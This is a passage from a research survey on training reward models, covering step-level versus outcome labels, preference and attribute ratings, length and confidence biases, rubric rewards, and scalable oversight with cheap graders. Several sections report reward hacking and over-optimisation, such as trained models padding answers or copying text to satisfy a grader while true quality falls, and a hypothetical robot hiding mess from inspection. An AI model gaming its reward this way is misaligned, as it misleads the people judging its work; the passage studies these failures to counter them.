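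Zhang and colleagues also varied how many of the eight completions had to succeed before a step counted as correct. Results were best when one success was enough, and got steadily worse as the requirement rose. Under the one-success rule, many mistaken steps count as correct, as the example with three recoveries shows, but a stricter rule evidently marks too many sound steps as wrong.

### Keeping only the labels that agree

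Their remedy was to combine two cheap labelling methods with different weaknesses. They used a larger language model to locate the first error in each solution, used completions to do the same, and kept only the solutions on which the two methods agreed. This left about 40 per cent of the 860,000 examples. A model trained on those did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the completion labels, and about as well as one trained on all the larger model's labels.

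A verdict is more likely to be right when two judges agree on it. If one judge is right on 70 per cent of steps, the other is right on 80 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated, they are both right on 56 per cent of steps and both wrong on 6 per cent. They therefore agree on 62 per cent of steps, and about 90 per cent of those shared verdicts are right. The gain is smaller if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. The filter probably also removes many of the hardest problems, where completions are least reliable and a model most needs instruction.

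The team's released 7-billion-parameter model, trained on filtered labels, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6 on best-of-8. It beat the model trained on human labels by 17 points at finding errors, although their training sets also differed in problems and solutions. It also beat the much larger model that had supplied the verdicts, which scored 61.2. So cheap labels can work better than a fixed set of human ones, if the method for choosing them doesn't rely on the final answer alone.

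### Right answers reached by wrong steps

Testing a reward model only on whether the solution it picks has the right answer can hide a failure to judge steps. Suppose one of eight solutions reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel out, and the other seven are wrong throughout. A reward model that penalizes the two errors may pick another solution and be marked wrong, while one that misses them is marked correct.

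Zhang and colleagues had people read a sample of solutions in which one of the Qwen models reached the right answer. A substantial share contained errors, and the share rose as problems got harder. ProcessBench includes 521 solutions that have a right answer but contain an error. The model trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels found the error in 3.8 per cent of them, averaged over the four collections, compared with 38.2 per cent for the model trained on human labels and 53.9 per cent for the released 7-billion-parameter model.

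Two reward models built with the log-ratio method found 23.5 and 27.4 per cent of these errors. They also did worse than most on ProcessBench as a whole, scoring about 31. The method's good results in choosing answers don't extend to locating mistakes, at least in these two models.

Zhang and colleagues also found that several publicly available process reward models, including both log-ratio models, gave the lowest score in a solution to the final step more than 40 per cent of the time. That step usually contains the answer, so the models were largely judging the result instead of the working, which they had been built to judge.

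The way developers combine step scores matters for the same reason. If each score is the chance that its own step is correct, multiplying the scores or taking the lowest makes sense. If each is the chance of eventually getting the right answer, the last score already reflects the earlier steps. When five steps each leave an 80 per cent chance of success, multiplying their scores gives 0.33, although the solution's real chance is 0.8. Using the last score did work better for models trained on completions, and worse for those trained on verdicts from people or the larger model.

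### Are outcome labels enough in theory?

The strongest argument for outcome labels comes from Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They assume that a solution's outcome is the sum of hidden rewards for its steps. A learner who sees only the totals looks for step rewards whose sums match them. It then uses those rewards to predict how well a new way of solving problems would do. With high probability, the error of that prediction is at most of the order of

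H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

where *H* is the number of steps, *n* the number of labelled solutions, |R| the number of reward functions under consideration and δ the allowed chance of failure. *C* measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new method takes any particular step, in any particular situation, more often than the training data do.

Guarantees for learners who see every step reward depend on the same *C*. The outcome learner's guarantee is worse only in how it depends on *H*, though the difference can be large. Under this bound, solutions twice as long need eight times as many labels for the same error. Jia and colleagues conclude that any large advantage of process supervision in practice probably comes from weak algorithms, not from a lack of information in the outcomes.

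Totals can be so informative because different solutions pass through the same situations. Suppose openings A and B lead to the same position, from which a solver can continue with ending C or D. If A followed by C scores 1, B followed by C scores 0.4, and A followed by D scores 0.7, then B followed by D must score 0.1. The learner can work this out without having seen that combination, though it needs to have seen each part.

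In this example, adding 0.2 to both openings and subtracting 0.2 from both endings changes no total, so the data can't determine the rewards of the individual parts. The theorem's guarantee covers only predictions about whole solutions. That is enough for training a model to get answers right, but it doesn't ensure that the rewards will show a teacher which step is wrong.

Language models also fit the coverage condition poorly. For a language model, the situation is all the text written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of DPO that covering steps then amounts to covering entire solutions. If a new model is twice as likely as the old one to take the right step at each of ten points, the factor for the whole solution is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The theorem still holds, but its bound may be too loose to be useful.

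They separately warn that rewarding steps by their chance of success, as the completion method does, can favour the wrong solution when the rewards are added up. Suppose that after one opening the current model has a 60 per cent chance of success whatever it does next. After another opening its chance is only 10 per cent, because it usually misses the one continuation that is certain to work. The first route earns 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the second, with the right continuation, earns 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1. Training would push the model towards the first route, which fails 40 per cent of the time, instead of the one that is certain to work.

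Rewarding the *change* in the chance of success avoids this. If the chance was 0.3 at the start, the total reward is 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 for the first route and −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7 for the second. The intermediate values cancel, so the total always equals the final chance minus the initial one. Jia and colleagues prove that rewards of this kind lead to the same best strategy as the true rewards. The log-ratio step rewards are also differences between successive estimates, which is an advantage.

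But a change in the chance of success still doesn't show whether the step is correct. A true but useless remark leaves the chance unchanged, and so does a false remark that the rest of the solution ignores. Zhang and colleagues' central objection to completion labels is that they forecast success, which depends on the model that continues from the step, instead of measuring whether the step itself is correct. This problem remains under any coverage condition.

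*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) described a full account of when process supervision helps as an open problem and aimed to provide one. But in its formulation, the learner has to judge whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer, even when it is trained on labels for every step. Comparing step labels with final-answer labels on that task can't show which are better for finding mistakes.

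### How few step labels are enough?

If outcome labels can't define a correct step, some fine labels are needed, but a capable model may not need many. On ProcessBench, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 when simply asked to check the solutions, while the Qwen team's best process reward model, which had 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models are far better at mathematics.

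Outcome labels may have indirectly helped models learn to judge single steps, since developers train many reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. If so, human step labels would matter more for measuring how often a model's checks are right than for teaching it to check.

Completion labels need the same kind of test. Because their errors depend on how hard the problem is, a pilot should sample its human-checked steps separately from easy and hard problems. Zhang and colleagues say that better ways to use existing human step labels remain largely unexplored, and suggest starting with a high-quality set and gradually adding weaker labels.

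## Do overall preferences and ratings of separate qualities improve each other?

Most requests to language models, such as those for advice, explanations or drafts, have no single correct answer to check against, so developers train reward models on people's opinions of the answers. The most common kind of opinion is a *preference*, a choice of the better of two answers. An *attribute rating* gives finer detail by scoring one answer on several separate qualities, such as correctness, helpfulness and verbosity. Public collections of preferences contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, whereas HelpSteer2, one of the few good sets of human attribute ratings, covers about 20,000 answers.

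### What a preference leaves out

The usual loss for preferences comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model gives A a probability of 0.73. The usual negative-logarithm loss is then 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Adding ten points to both scores does not change the probability or the loss, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same question.

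The loss for attribute ratings is the usual regression loss, the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings, summed over the attributes. Suppose an annotator rates two answers from 0 to 4.

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Answer B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

If the annotator prefers B, a reward model can fit that choice by rewarding either accuracy or brevity. If the annotator prefers A, the model can fit that choice by rewarding length, and the label does not record that A contains a mistake. The ratings record the differences in both accuracy and length, whichever answer the annotator prefers.

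*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when a fixed formula computes the preference from the ratings, the preference adds no information to them. Real annotators don't follow a formula. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings and preferences for the same answers. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5 per cent of cases. The preference is coarser because it merges all the qualities, but it can be more sensitive to small differences in overall quality.

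Early work treated the two kinds of label as alternatives. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), the same workers either marked three types of error in one answer or compared four answers in pairs. Both tasks took about six minutes per question. A reward model for completeness alone picked the better of two answers 70.9 per cent of the time, while one trained on overall preferences was right 57.2 per cent of the time on its own task. People judged the language model trained on the separate rewards better overall than the one trained on overall preferences in 30.5 per cent of comparisons and worse in 24.5 per cent, even though the second model had been trained on that kind of judgement.

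The separate rewards also conflicted. When Wu and colleagues removed the reward for relevance, answers grew 76 per cent longer because the model copied large amounts of text from its sources, which made the answers seem complete.

### Two heads on one representation

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on overall preferences and attribute ratings at once. One linear head on a language model's representation computes a preference score, and a second computes the attribute scores. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on the preferences plus the regression loss on the ratings. The two datasets need not contain the same answers.

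The researchers, from Pennsylvania State University and Amazon, offer two theorems to explain why both heads should gain. The first states that

average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε

where *c* is larger the more closely good ratings and preferences go together. An answer with a high preference score should therefore have decent attribute scores too. But the proof takes the representation as given and solves for each head separately, so the inequality would hold just as well if nobody had trained the heads together. The constant ε could also be large enough to make the guarantee worthless.

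The second theorem is more relevant. *Fisher information* measures how precisely data determine a parameter, and the information from independent labels adds up. If the ratings alone would estimate a shared parameter with a variance of 1/100 and the preferences alone with a variance of 1/300, together they would give a variance of 1/400. Both heads use that parameter, so both become more accurate. But the argument assumes that the estimates are unbiased, and the main worry about preferences is that they may introduce bias.

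Zhang and colleagues' experiments used either 400,000 preferences with 240,000 ratings written by GPT models, or 40,000 preferences with HelpSteer2's 20,000 human ratings. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. Guessing scores 50.

| Language model and preferences | Attribute head alone | Attribute head, joint | Preference head alone | Preference head, joint |
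|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 50.6 | 63.6 | 68.2 | 72.8 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 55.8 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 80.7 | 76.3 | 79.8 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 66.0 | 79.9 | 68.5 | 77.8 |

Both heads improved in every setting, and the gains held over a wide range of weights on the attribute loss. At a weight of 0.01, the attribute head did slightly worse than when trained alone. The same was true of the preference head at a weight of 10.

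But RewardBench tests only which answer is better overall, and the researchers averaged the attribute head's scores for this test. The table therefore shows that the average ranks answers better after joint training, not that the correctness score is closer to the rating a person would give.

Two other results suggest that much of the gain was in learning to rank. In one, Zhang and colleagues derived the preferences from the attribute ratings, so the preferences added no new human judgement. Joint training still raised the attribute head's score by 5.5 points on one dataset and 6.3 on another, though from close to chance.

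In the other, a small network trained on the preferences set the weight of each attribute, replacing the plain average. The Mistral model with 40,000 preferences rose from 79.9 to 89.0, marginally ahead of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same ratings (88.8). An earlier reward model called ArmoRM had a similar design. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), ArmoRM learns the attributes first and then uses preferences only to learn how to weigh them. That seems sensible, because preferences reflect how much people care about each of the qualities that the ratings describe.

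Different datasets often rate different qualities, which makes it harder to train on them together. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) leaves unrated qualities out of the loss, so one model can learn from several sets of ratings and from preferences.

### What happens when a model trains against the score

A reward model can rank ordinary answers well and still fail when another model is trained to maximise its score. *Over-optimisation* is training against an imperfect score until the score rises while true quality falls. Zhang and colleagues tested for it by training Gemma 2B against each reward model with reinforcement learning, without the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model. In a second test, they picked the highest-scoring of up to 405 answers. They used a larger reward model, trained on a full set of preferences, as a proxy for true quality.

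With a reward model trained on preferences alone, quality rose slowly and then fell while its score kept climbing, whereas quality kept rising with the joint model's preference head. The joint model also did best when the preferences and the test questions came from different collections. In that setting, adding the scores of two separately trained models helped under reinforcement learning. When picking from many answers, however, the combined score did worse than the preference model alone, because the separate attribute model was so weak.

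GPT-4o, as a judge, chose the model trained against the joint reward over the model trained against preferences alone in 75.7 per cent of comparisons, and in 71.3 per cent when both had more data.

These are large differences, but the model used to measure quality was itself a preference model and could share the preferences' biases. Zhang and colleagues also used the joint model's attribute head to score the answers. Training against preferences alone had raised complexity and verbosity and lowered helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Training against the joint reward raised all five, including verbosity.

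### Both labels from the same annotators

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 allows a cleaner comparison because both kinds of label describe the same answers. Annotators first rated each answer on five attributes, then recorded which of the two was better and by how much, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs where those three still differed widely or averaged out to a tie. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect, though discarding disagreements was bound to raise it.

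Two loss functions use the strength of preference, *m*. The *margin* loss subtracts *m* from the difference in scores before computing the probability, so the model has to score two answers further apart when the preference is stronger. The *scaled* loss multiplies the ordinary loss by *m*, which is like showing the model a "much better" pair three times. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for a 70-billion-parameter model.

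| Training | Ordinary loss | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then preferences | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The model trained on helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0. Only further training with the scaled loss improved on that, reaching 93.7, and moving the parameters about one and a half times as far in the same direction raised the score to 94.1. With about 3,000 test items, each score has a sampling error of roughly half a point, so the 0.7-point gain from combining the labels is suggestive at best. The small models gained far more, but they had more room to improve and their preferences covered many additional answers.

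Training on all five attributes gave a score of 92.4, slightly lower than training on helpfulness alone. Adding separate ratings of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity did not improve this model's ability to pick the better answer.

NVIDIA's later work relies more on preferences. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 pairs with preference strengths and trained on them with the scaled loss, without attribute ratings. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model that uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, with neither attribute ratings nor preference strengths. A team that had both kinds of label evidently didn't find the ratings indispensable, though this doesn't prove that they are useless.

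### Do the preferences pass on their biases?

When people judge overall quality, they reward some things they shouldn't. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that factual errors lowered crowd workers' overall scores much less than refusals to answer did. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores.

Asking workers about errors separately didn't remove the bias. Compared with the researchers' own careful checks, workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also marked answers as less factual when the answers were written for a different question, which doesn't affect whether the statements are true. Annotators who dislike an answer seem to mark it down on every quality. Ratings of separate qualities can therefore be biased even before a model learns them alongside overall preferences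 in a shared representation.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measured how style affects reward models. In its example, one reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause of padding to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

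Across the whole test, a leading preference-trained model picked the right answer 89.0 per cent of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style, 74.7 per cent when the styles matched, and 46.6 per cent when the wrong answer was more elaborate. A much larger NVIDIA model trained on attribute ratings scored 81.0, 71.4 and 56.1 per cent in the same three cases. Style affected the NVIDIA model less, but in mathematics and code its correctness score hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

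An appendix by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to directly testing whether preferences bias the attribute scores. They ran *RM-Bench* on two models, one trained on ratings alone and the other on ratings and 40,000 preferences. The table shows how much higher each score is, on average, for the right answer than for the wrong one, in normalised units.

| Score | Training | Right answer more detailed | Same style | Right answer more concise |
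|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Ratings | −0.32 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Correctness | Both | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Helpfulness | Ratings | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Helpfulness | Both | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

When the model was trained on ratings alone, its correctness score was higher for whichever answer was shorter, and it did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones when their styles matched. Training on overall preferences as well made the score more accurate and removed this bias, so that the right answer scored higher by the same amount regardless of length.

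The helpfulness score improved too, but its bias changed direction. It had favoured shorter answers, and after joint training it favoured longer ones, with twice the lead when the right answer was also the more detailed. That is what one would expect if a taste for length had passed from the preferences into the ratings. The effect of detail was about 0.15 in either direction, a third of the effect of being right, so accepting the bias was worthwhile here. (The verbosity score became *lower* for longer answers, which is backwards unless the researchers had reversed its sign.)

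How much annotators favour longer answers depends on who they are and what they are told. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on their English data and another on data in 13 other languages, from a different company's annotators. When the wrong answer was wordy and the right one concise, the English model's accuracy fell from 84.6 to 59.8 per cent, while the multilingual model's fell only from 84.7 to 78.3. Annotators of the code examples were told to value comments and good style as well as correctness. A model trained on the code examples alone scored 94.0 when the right answer had the stylistic advantage and 52.2 when the wrong one did.

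Yet the English reward model produced the better language model. Training against it raised the score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0, compared with 69.8 for the multilingual reward model. Language models score the answers on this test, and they may also favor long ones.

### Removing a taste for length or confidence

Attempts to remove length bias can overshoot. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They compared a wrong answer with a concise correct one and with a correct one padded to nearly three times the length. An older model favoured the padding. Several newer models, trained on data chosen to avoid that bias, penalised padding so heavily that they often scored the wrong answer higher than the padded correct one. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it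 was stated flatly than when it was prefaced with "I'm not entirely sure".

As a remedy, they average the representations of padded answers, subtract the average for concise answers to the same questions, and scale the result to a unit vector **p**, whose direction tracks answer length. They then subtract from each representation its component along **p**, much as PCGrad does with conflicting gradients, so the head can no longer use that direction. This took few labels and reduced the biases for length, confidence and answer position without noticeably harming accuracy elsewhere. It did not work well for flattery or for a preference for particular models' writing styles, which don't lie along one direction.

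In a joint model, the verbosity head has to use a feature that the preference head should not use. A developer would have to remove that feature's direction for some heads and keep it for others.

Another remedy is to add artificial pairs of answers to the training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses pairs that contrast in features such as length, jargon, vagueness or flattery, and reports that this brings reward models closer to people's preferences. Separating only length from quality is probably not enough, since a method with one head for each still lost quality under reinforcement learning in over-optimisation tests by Zhang and colleagues.

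### Replacing the single score with a rubric

Recent work often breaks the judgement down further. A language model checks each answer against the criteria in a rubric written for that question, and the reward combines its verdicts. How the developer weights the criteria may matter little. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, fixed weights did about as well as weights that a language model chose for each task.

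The content of the criteria matters more. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had almost no relation to whether answers met the criteria that require something to be absent. A list mostly of things to include can therefore bring back the length bias that separate criteria were meant to expose. Training on criteria doesn't always lengthen answers, though. In *Autorubric* (2026), training on expert-written criteria for following instructions raised the rubric score from 0.756 to 0.795 while answers became a third shorter.

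Separate criteria don't prevent over-optimisation either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained models on rubrics and then scored their answers to medical questions against physicians' criteria. According to one language-model judge, coverage rose by 5.5 points while the score on the physicians' criteria fell by 28.1. According to a judge from the same family as the one used in training, coverage rose by 17.7 points and the score fell by only 8.2. A third judge scored all ten trained models below the untrained one, regardless of how the reward combined the criteria.

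Training had produced answers that suited the judge it used. Before training, 27.5 per cent of the physicians' criteria that earn an answer points were met according to the judge from that family but unmet according to the first judge. After training, the figure was 44 to 46 per cent. A developer who had measured the judge's reliability only on the original model's answers would have badly underestimated its errors on the trained model's answers.

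## How far can coarse signals help people oversee work they can barely judge?

One of the earliest ideas for scalable oversight was to supplement a small number of careful judgements with coarse signals that are easy to collect. Dario Amodei and colleagues illustrated the problem this addresses in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the developer would reward the robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn mostly from quicker checks, such as whether the user looks happy on walking in or whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained only on those checks could do well by hiding the mess under the rug.

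Their main proposal was *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, in which the agent sees its true reward for only a small fraction of its attempts. It must learn which readily available signals predict that reward, and when they stop predicting it. Amodei and colleagues suggest that this would discourage hiding the mess, because a hidden mess makes the user's reaction a worse guide to the true reward. This depends on the inspector sometimes checking for hidden messes. They also list *distant supervision*, which gives the system noisy hints about the right evaluation, or facts about its decisions in aggregate.

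### Expensive judgements and unreliable ones

Someone with a few hours could inspect the office properly, but other work is hard to judge even with plenty of time. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, distinguishes the high cost of frequent human evaluation from the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour at all, such as a system's summary of a whole book. Mallen and Belrose define scalable oversight only as the problem of making high-quality supervision cheaper.

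Coarse labels reduce cost, but they can't make fine judgements more reliable. Suppose careful judges give a score of *t* + *c*, where *t* is the true quality and *c* is an error that all careful judges share. A developer who corrects a million quick scores with a few hundred careful ones can estimate *t* + *c* well, but buying more labels of either kind won't remove *c*. The method works when careful judgement is reliable, because *c* is then close to zero. But when nobody can judge the work reliably, *c* may be larger than the differences in quality the developer wants to measure.

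*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes a similar distinction. It treats mistakes caused by limited time, attention or care as tractable, but predicts that human feedback on very advanced systems will be biased in unknown ways, which makes the bias hard to model.

Other methods try to reduce *c* directly. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. In AI-assisted review, a model helps the person find and check possible errors. Samuel Bowman and colleagues tested a very simple kind of assistance in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People chatted with an unreliable language model while answering exam questions and, under a time limit, questions about long texts. They did substantially better than the model alone and better than people without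 help.

Developers can combine the two approaches, using assistance to improve each fine label and coarse labels to reduce the number of fine labels they need. The benefits don't simply multiply, because assistance can weaken the correlation between coarse and fine labels, and coarse labels add less when that correlation is weaker. At a correlation of 0.7, an unlimited supply of coarse labels roughly doubles the value of the fine ones. If assisted reviewers start finding faults that quick readers miss, the correlation might fall to 0.5, and the coarse labels would then increase that value by only a third.

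### Close calls and hidden differences

When people split evenly between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may contain a serious flaw that few people notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models both cases with one equation. The log-odds that a person picks the better answer are

default + attention × true difference

where the default covers anything that sways a choice regardless of quality, such as order or format. Ordinary reward models based on the Bradley–Terry formula leave out the default and assume that attention is always the same. The table shows what happens when it isn't.

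| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Default | Share picking the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal answers, read closely | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 55% |
| Very different answers, skimmed | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 55% |
| Very different, skimmed, worse one more polished | 2 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 43% |
| Very different, read closely, worse one more polished | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 82% |

A reward model can't distinguish the first two rows. Xing proves that the number of labels needed to identify the better answer grows with 1/(attention² × difference²), so a tenth of the attention requires a hundred times as many labels. In the third row, extra labels only make the developer more certain of the wrong answer.

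Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when most people pick the better option in every pair. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. People pick A over B 52 per cent of the time, A over C 55 per cent, and B over C 75 per cent, because C's flaws stand out only beside B. If people compare each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by total wins. B wins 61.5 per cent of its comparisons and A wins 53.5 per cent, so the model wrongly ranks B first.

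Xing found that votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models, contain more circular preferences than chance would produce. Uneven attention could explain this, but so could differences in what voters want.

Xing considers an oversight method useful to the extent that it increases attention to the comparisons that matter. A developer could send some evenly split pairs to a careful judge, who can tell whether each is a close call or has a hidden difference. Response times may help to choose the pairs, since in a separate set of visual comparisons they contained information about the size of a difference that single choices did not.

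### Training against a cheap grader, then correcting it

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a modern version of the plan to combine frequent cheap evaluations with occasional expensive ones on two tasks with no answer key. Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote plans for the first experiment in an AI safety project. A stronger model stood in for the human expert, writing a detailed critique of each piece and then scoring it from 0 to 100.

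The grader was a copy of the writer (the model in training), prompted to score the kind of work the writer produced. The researchers trained the writer to get higher scores from this grader. The expert periodically scored a sample of the new work, and training paused once those scores began to fall. The expert then critiqued some of the writer's latest work, the researchers used the critiques to update the grader, and training resumed. In the versions that fine-tuned the grader, the researchers updated it on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for the expert's scores to fall.

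For comparison, Ye and Benton trained each writer directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. This raised the expert's score by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. The table shows how much of that gain the other methods achieved, and how many times fewer expert judgements they used.

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
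| Cheap grader, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Grader's prompt updated with a rubric | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on critiques | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer; or 100%, 3 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |

Rewriting the grader's instructions helped with the stories, but nearly all the improvement came by the first update. For the plans, rewriting the instructions did no better than leaving the grader unchanged. Fine-tuning worked much better for both, though it needed a large first batch of critiques. With only a small first batch, the story grader agreed less with the expert than it had before fine-tuning.

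Updating the grader on newer stories made it more useful for training. Ye and Benton used graders from successive rounds to each train a new story writer from scratch. All the graders agreed about equally well with the expert on the untrained model's stories. However, the graders that had also learned from critiques of later stories recovered the whole gain, while the one that had seen critiques only of the untrained model's stories did not.

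If the cheap grader's scores correlate positively with the expert's, training against the cheap grader should, to a first approximation, also raise the expert's score. In practice, the expert's score sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive, so developers need to keep checking the expert's scores directly.

### Are written critiques better than scores?

Ye and Benton also fine-tuned a story grader on the expert's scores alone, using as many expert judgements as in their largest experiment with critiques. The writer over-optimised against this grader within 200 steps of each grader update. Graders trained on critiques were much more robust, so the researchers could wait 500 to 800 steps between updates. A grader trained on critiques alone did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores.

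This suggests that an expert who has already read a piece closely should write down the reasons as well as the score. But the graders trained on critiques also wrote out their reasoning before scoring, while the other kind produced a number directly from the model's representation. Some of the extra robustness could come from that step rather than from the critiques. The comparison also covered only the smaller model and the story task.

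The method still needs a lot of expert work: roughly 3,000 judgements if it reduces the number fifty-fold, or 7,500 if it reduces it twenty-fold. If a human expert spent two hours on each, as the teacher does on an essay, that would take 6,000 or 15,000 hours and cost about $0.5 million or $1.3 million at Mercor's average rate of $86 an hour. Human experts may also be less consistent than a single model, whose repeated scores for a story typically varied by four or five points. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

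### Learning from a weaker teacher

All of this assumes that an expert can judge the target task. When no one can, a developer has to train on weaker evidence and hope that the model generalises well. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues studied this as *weak-to-strong generalisation*. They used a small language model in place of the human supervisor, trained a larger model on its error-prone labels, and measured how much the larger model outperformed the small one.

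The larger model can surpass its teacher if it already has the ability and the labels only need to indicate which ability to use. It can also learn to copy the teacher's mistakes. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, analyse this in a linear model. Training fits the weak labels, with a pull of strength η (eta) towards what the strong model did before. When the weak teacher is biased, the expected squared error is at least

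(1/(1 + η))² × teacher's squared bias + (η/(1 + η))² × original model's squared bias

If both squared biases equal 1, this reaches its minimum of 0.5 at η = 1. Both sources are biased relative to the target, so more weak labels can't bring the error to zero.

Their alternative is to have the strong model rewrite the labels before it is trained on them. The developer shows it some of the weak teacher's answers as examples, asks it to answer other questions in the same way, and trains it on the new answers. In one experiment, the weak teacher answered questions in the style of a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it wrongly named John Wayne. The strong model, GPT-3.5, was shown other pirate answers and kept the style, but correctly named Paul Newman.

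Training a strong model on weak labels works when the examples make clear what the developer wants despite their errors. The theory ensures this by assuming that the weak labels don't overlap with any of the strong model's other behaviours, but real labels often do. For example, if quick readers consistently praise confident essays, a strong model could reasonably infer that the developer wants confidence.

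### Flawed labels on hard tasks or good labels on easy ones?

People who can't solve a hard problem can still provide training data by attempting it anyway or by solving easier problems correctly. In *Guiding Through Complexity*, He, Yin and Peng (2024) compared these two kinds of data in mathematics. They had a language model split each of about 42,000 hard problems into two or three easier ones, then replaced a chosen share of the correct solutions with wrong ones. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on either the hard problems or the easy ones and tested it on five sets of hard problems.

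The hard problems were better training data even when most of their solutions were wrong. Training on hard problems with 90 per cent of final answers wrong gave about 11 points higher accuracy on MATH than training on easy problems with 10 per cent wrong. On several tests, it also did better than training on easy problems with no wrong answers.

A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain mostly sound work. He et al. read 60 wrong solutions from each of several teacher models and counted the illogical or irrelevant steps, excluding steps that only carried forward an earlier wrong number. They found that 11.7 per cent of the steps in GPT-4o-mini's solutions were wrong, compared with 40 per cent for one version of Command-R. When about nine in ten final answers from each teacher were wrong, training on GPT-4o-mini's solutions gave 44.8 per cent accuracy on MATH, and training on Command-R's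 gave 32.8 per cent.

Labelling these solutions only as "wrong" would miss most of this difference. But the teachers also differed in other ways, such as how clearly they wrote. He and colleagues suggest adding wrong steps to one teacher's solutions as a cleaner test.

Solution length may also explain part of the result. In a small sample, solutions averaged 13 steps for the hard problems and 6 for the easy ones, so training on easy problems gave the model less practice at long arguments. The teachers were also generally more capable than the 8-billion-parameter model they taught, whereas a person supervising a system more capable than themselves is in the opposite position. The experiment gives a good reason to collect attempts at the real task, but it doesn't show that attempts by weaker teachers would work as well.

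Using both kinds of data helped a little. When half of the answers to the hard problems were wrong, adding the easy problems raised average accuracy from 35.4 to 36.0 per cent. Training twice as long on the hard problems alone lowered it to 33.0 per cent.

### When another feature is easier to find than the truth

Some methods aim to draw correct answers out of a model without labels on the target task. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them. Most used a *probe*, a linear head on a model's frozen representation. Some probes learned from labelled statements on a much easier task, such as judging which of two numbers is larger. Others were fitted without labels to separate contradictory statements along a direction in the representation. Other methods only changed the prompt.

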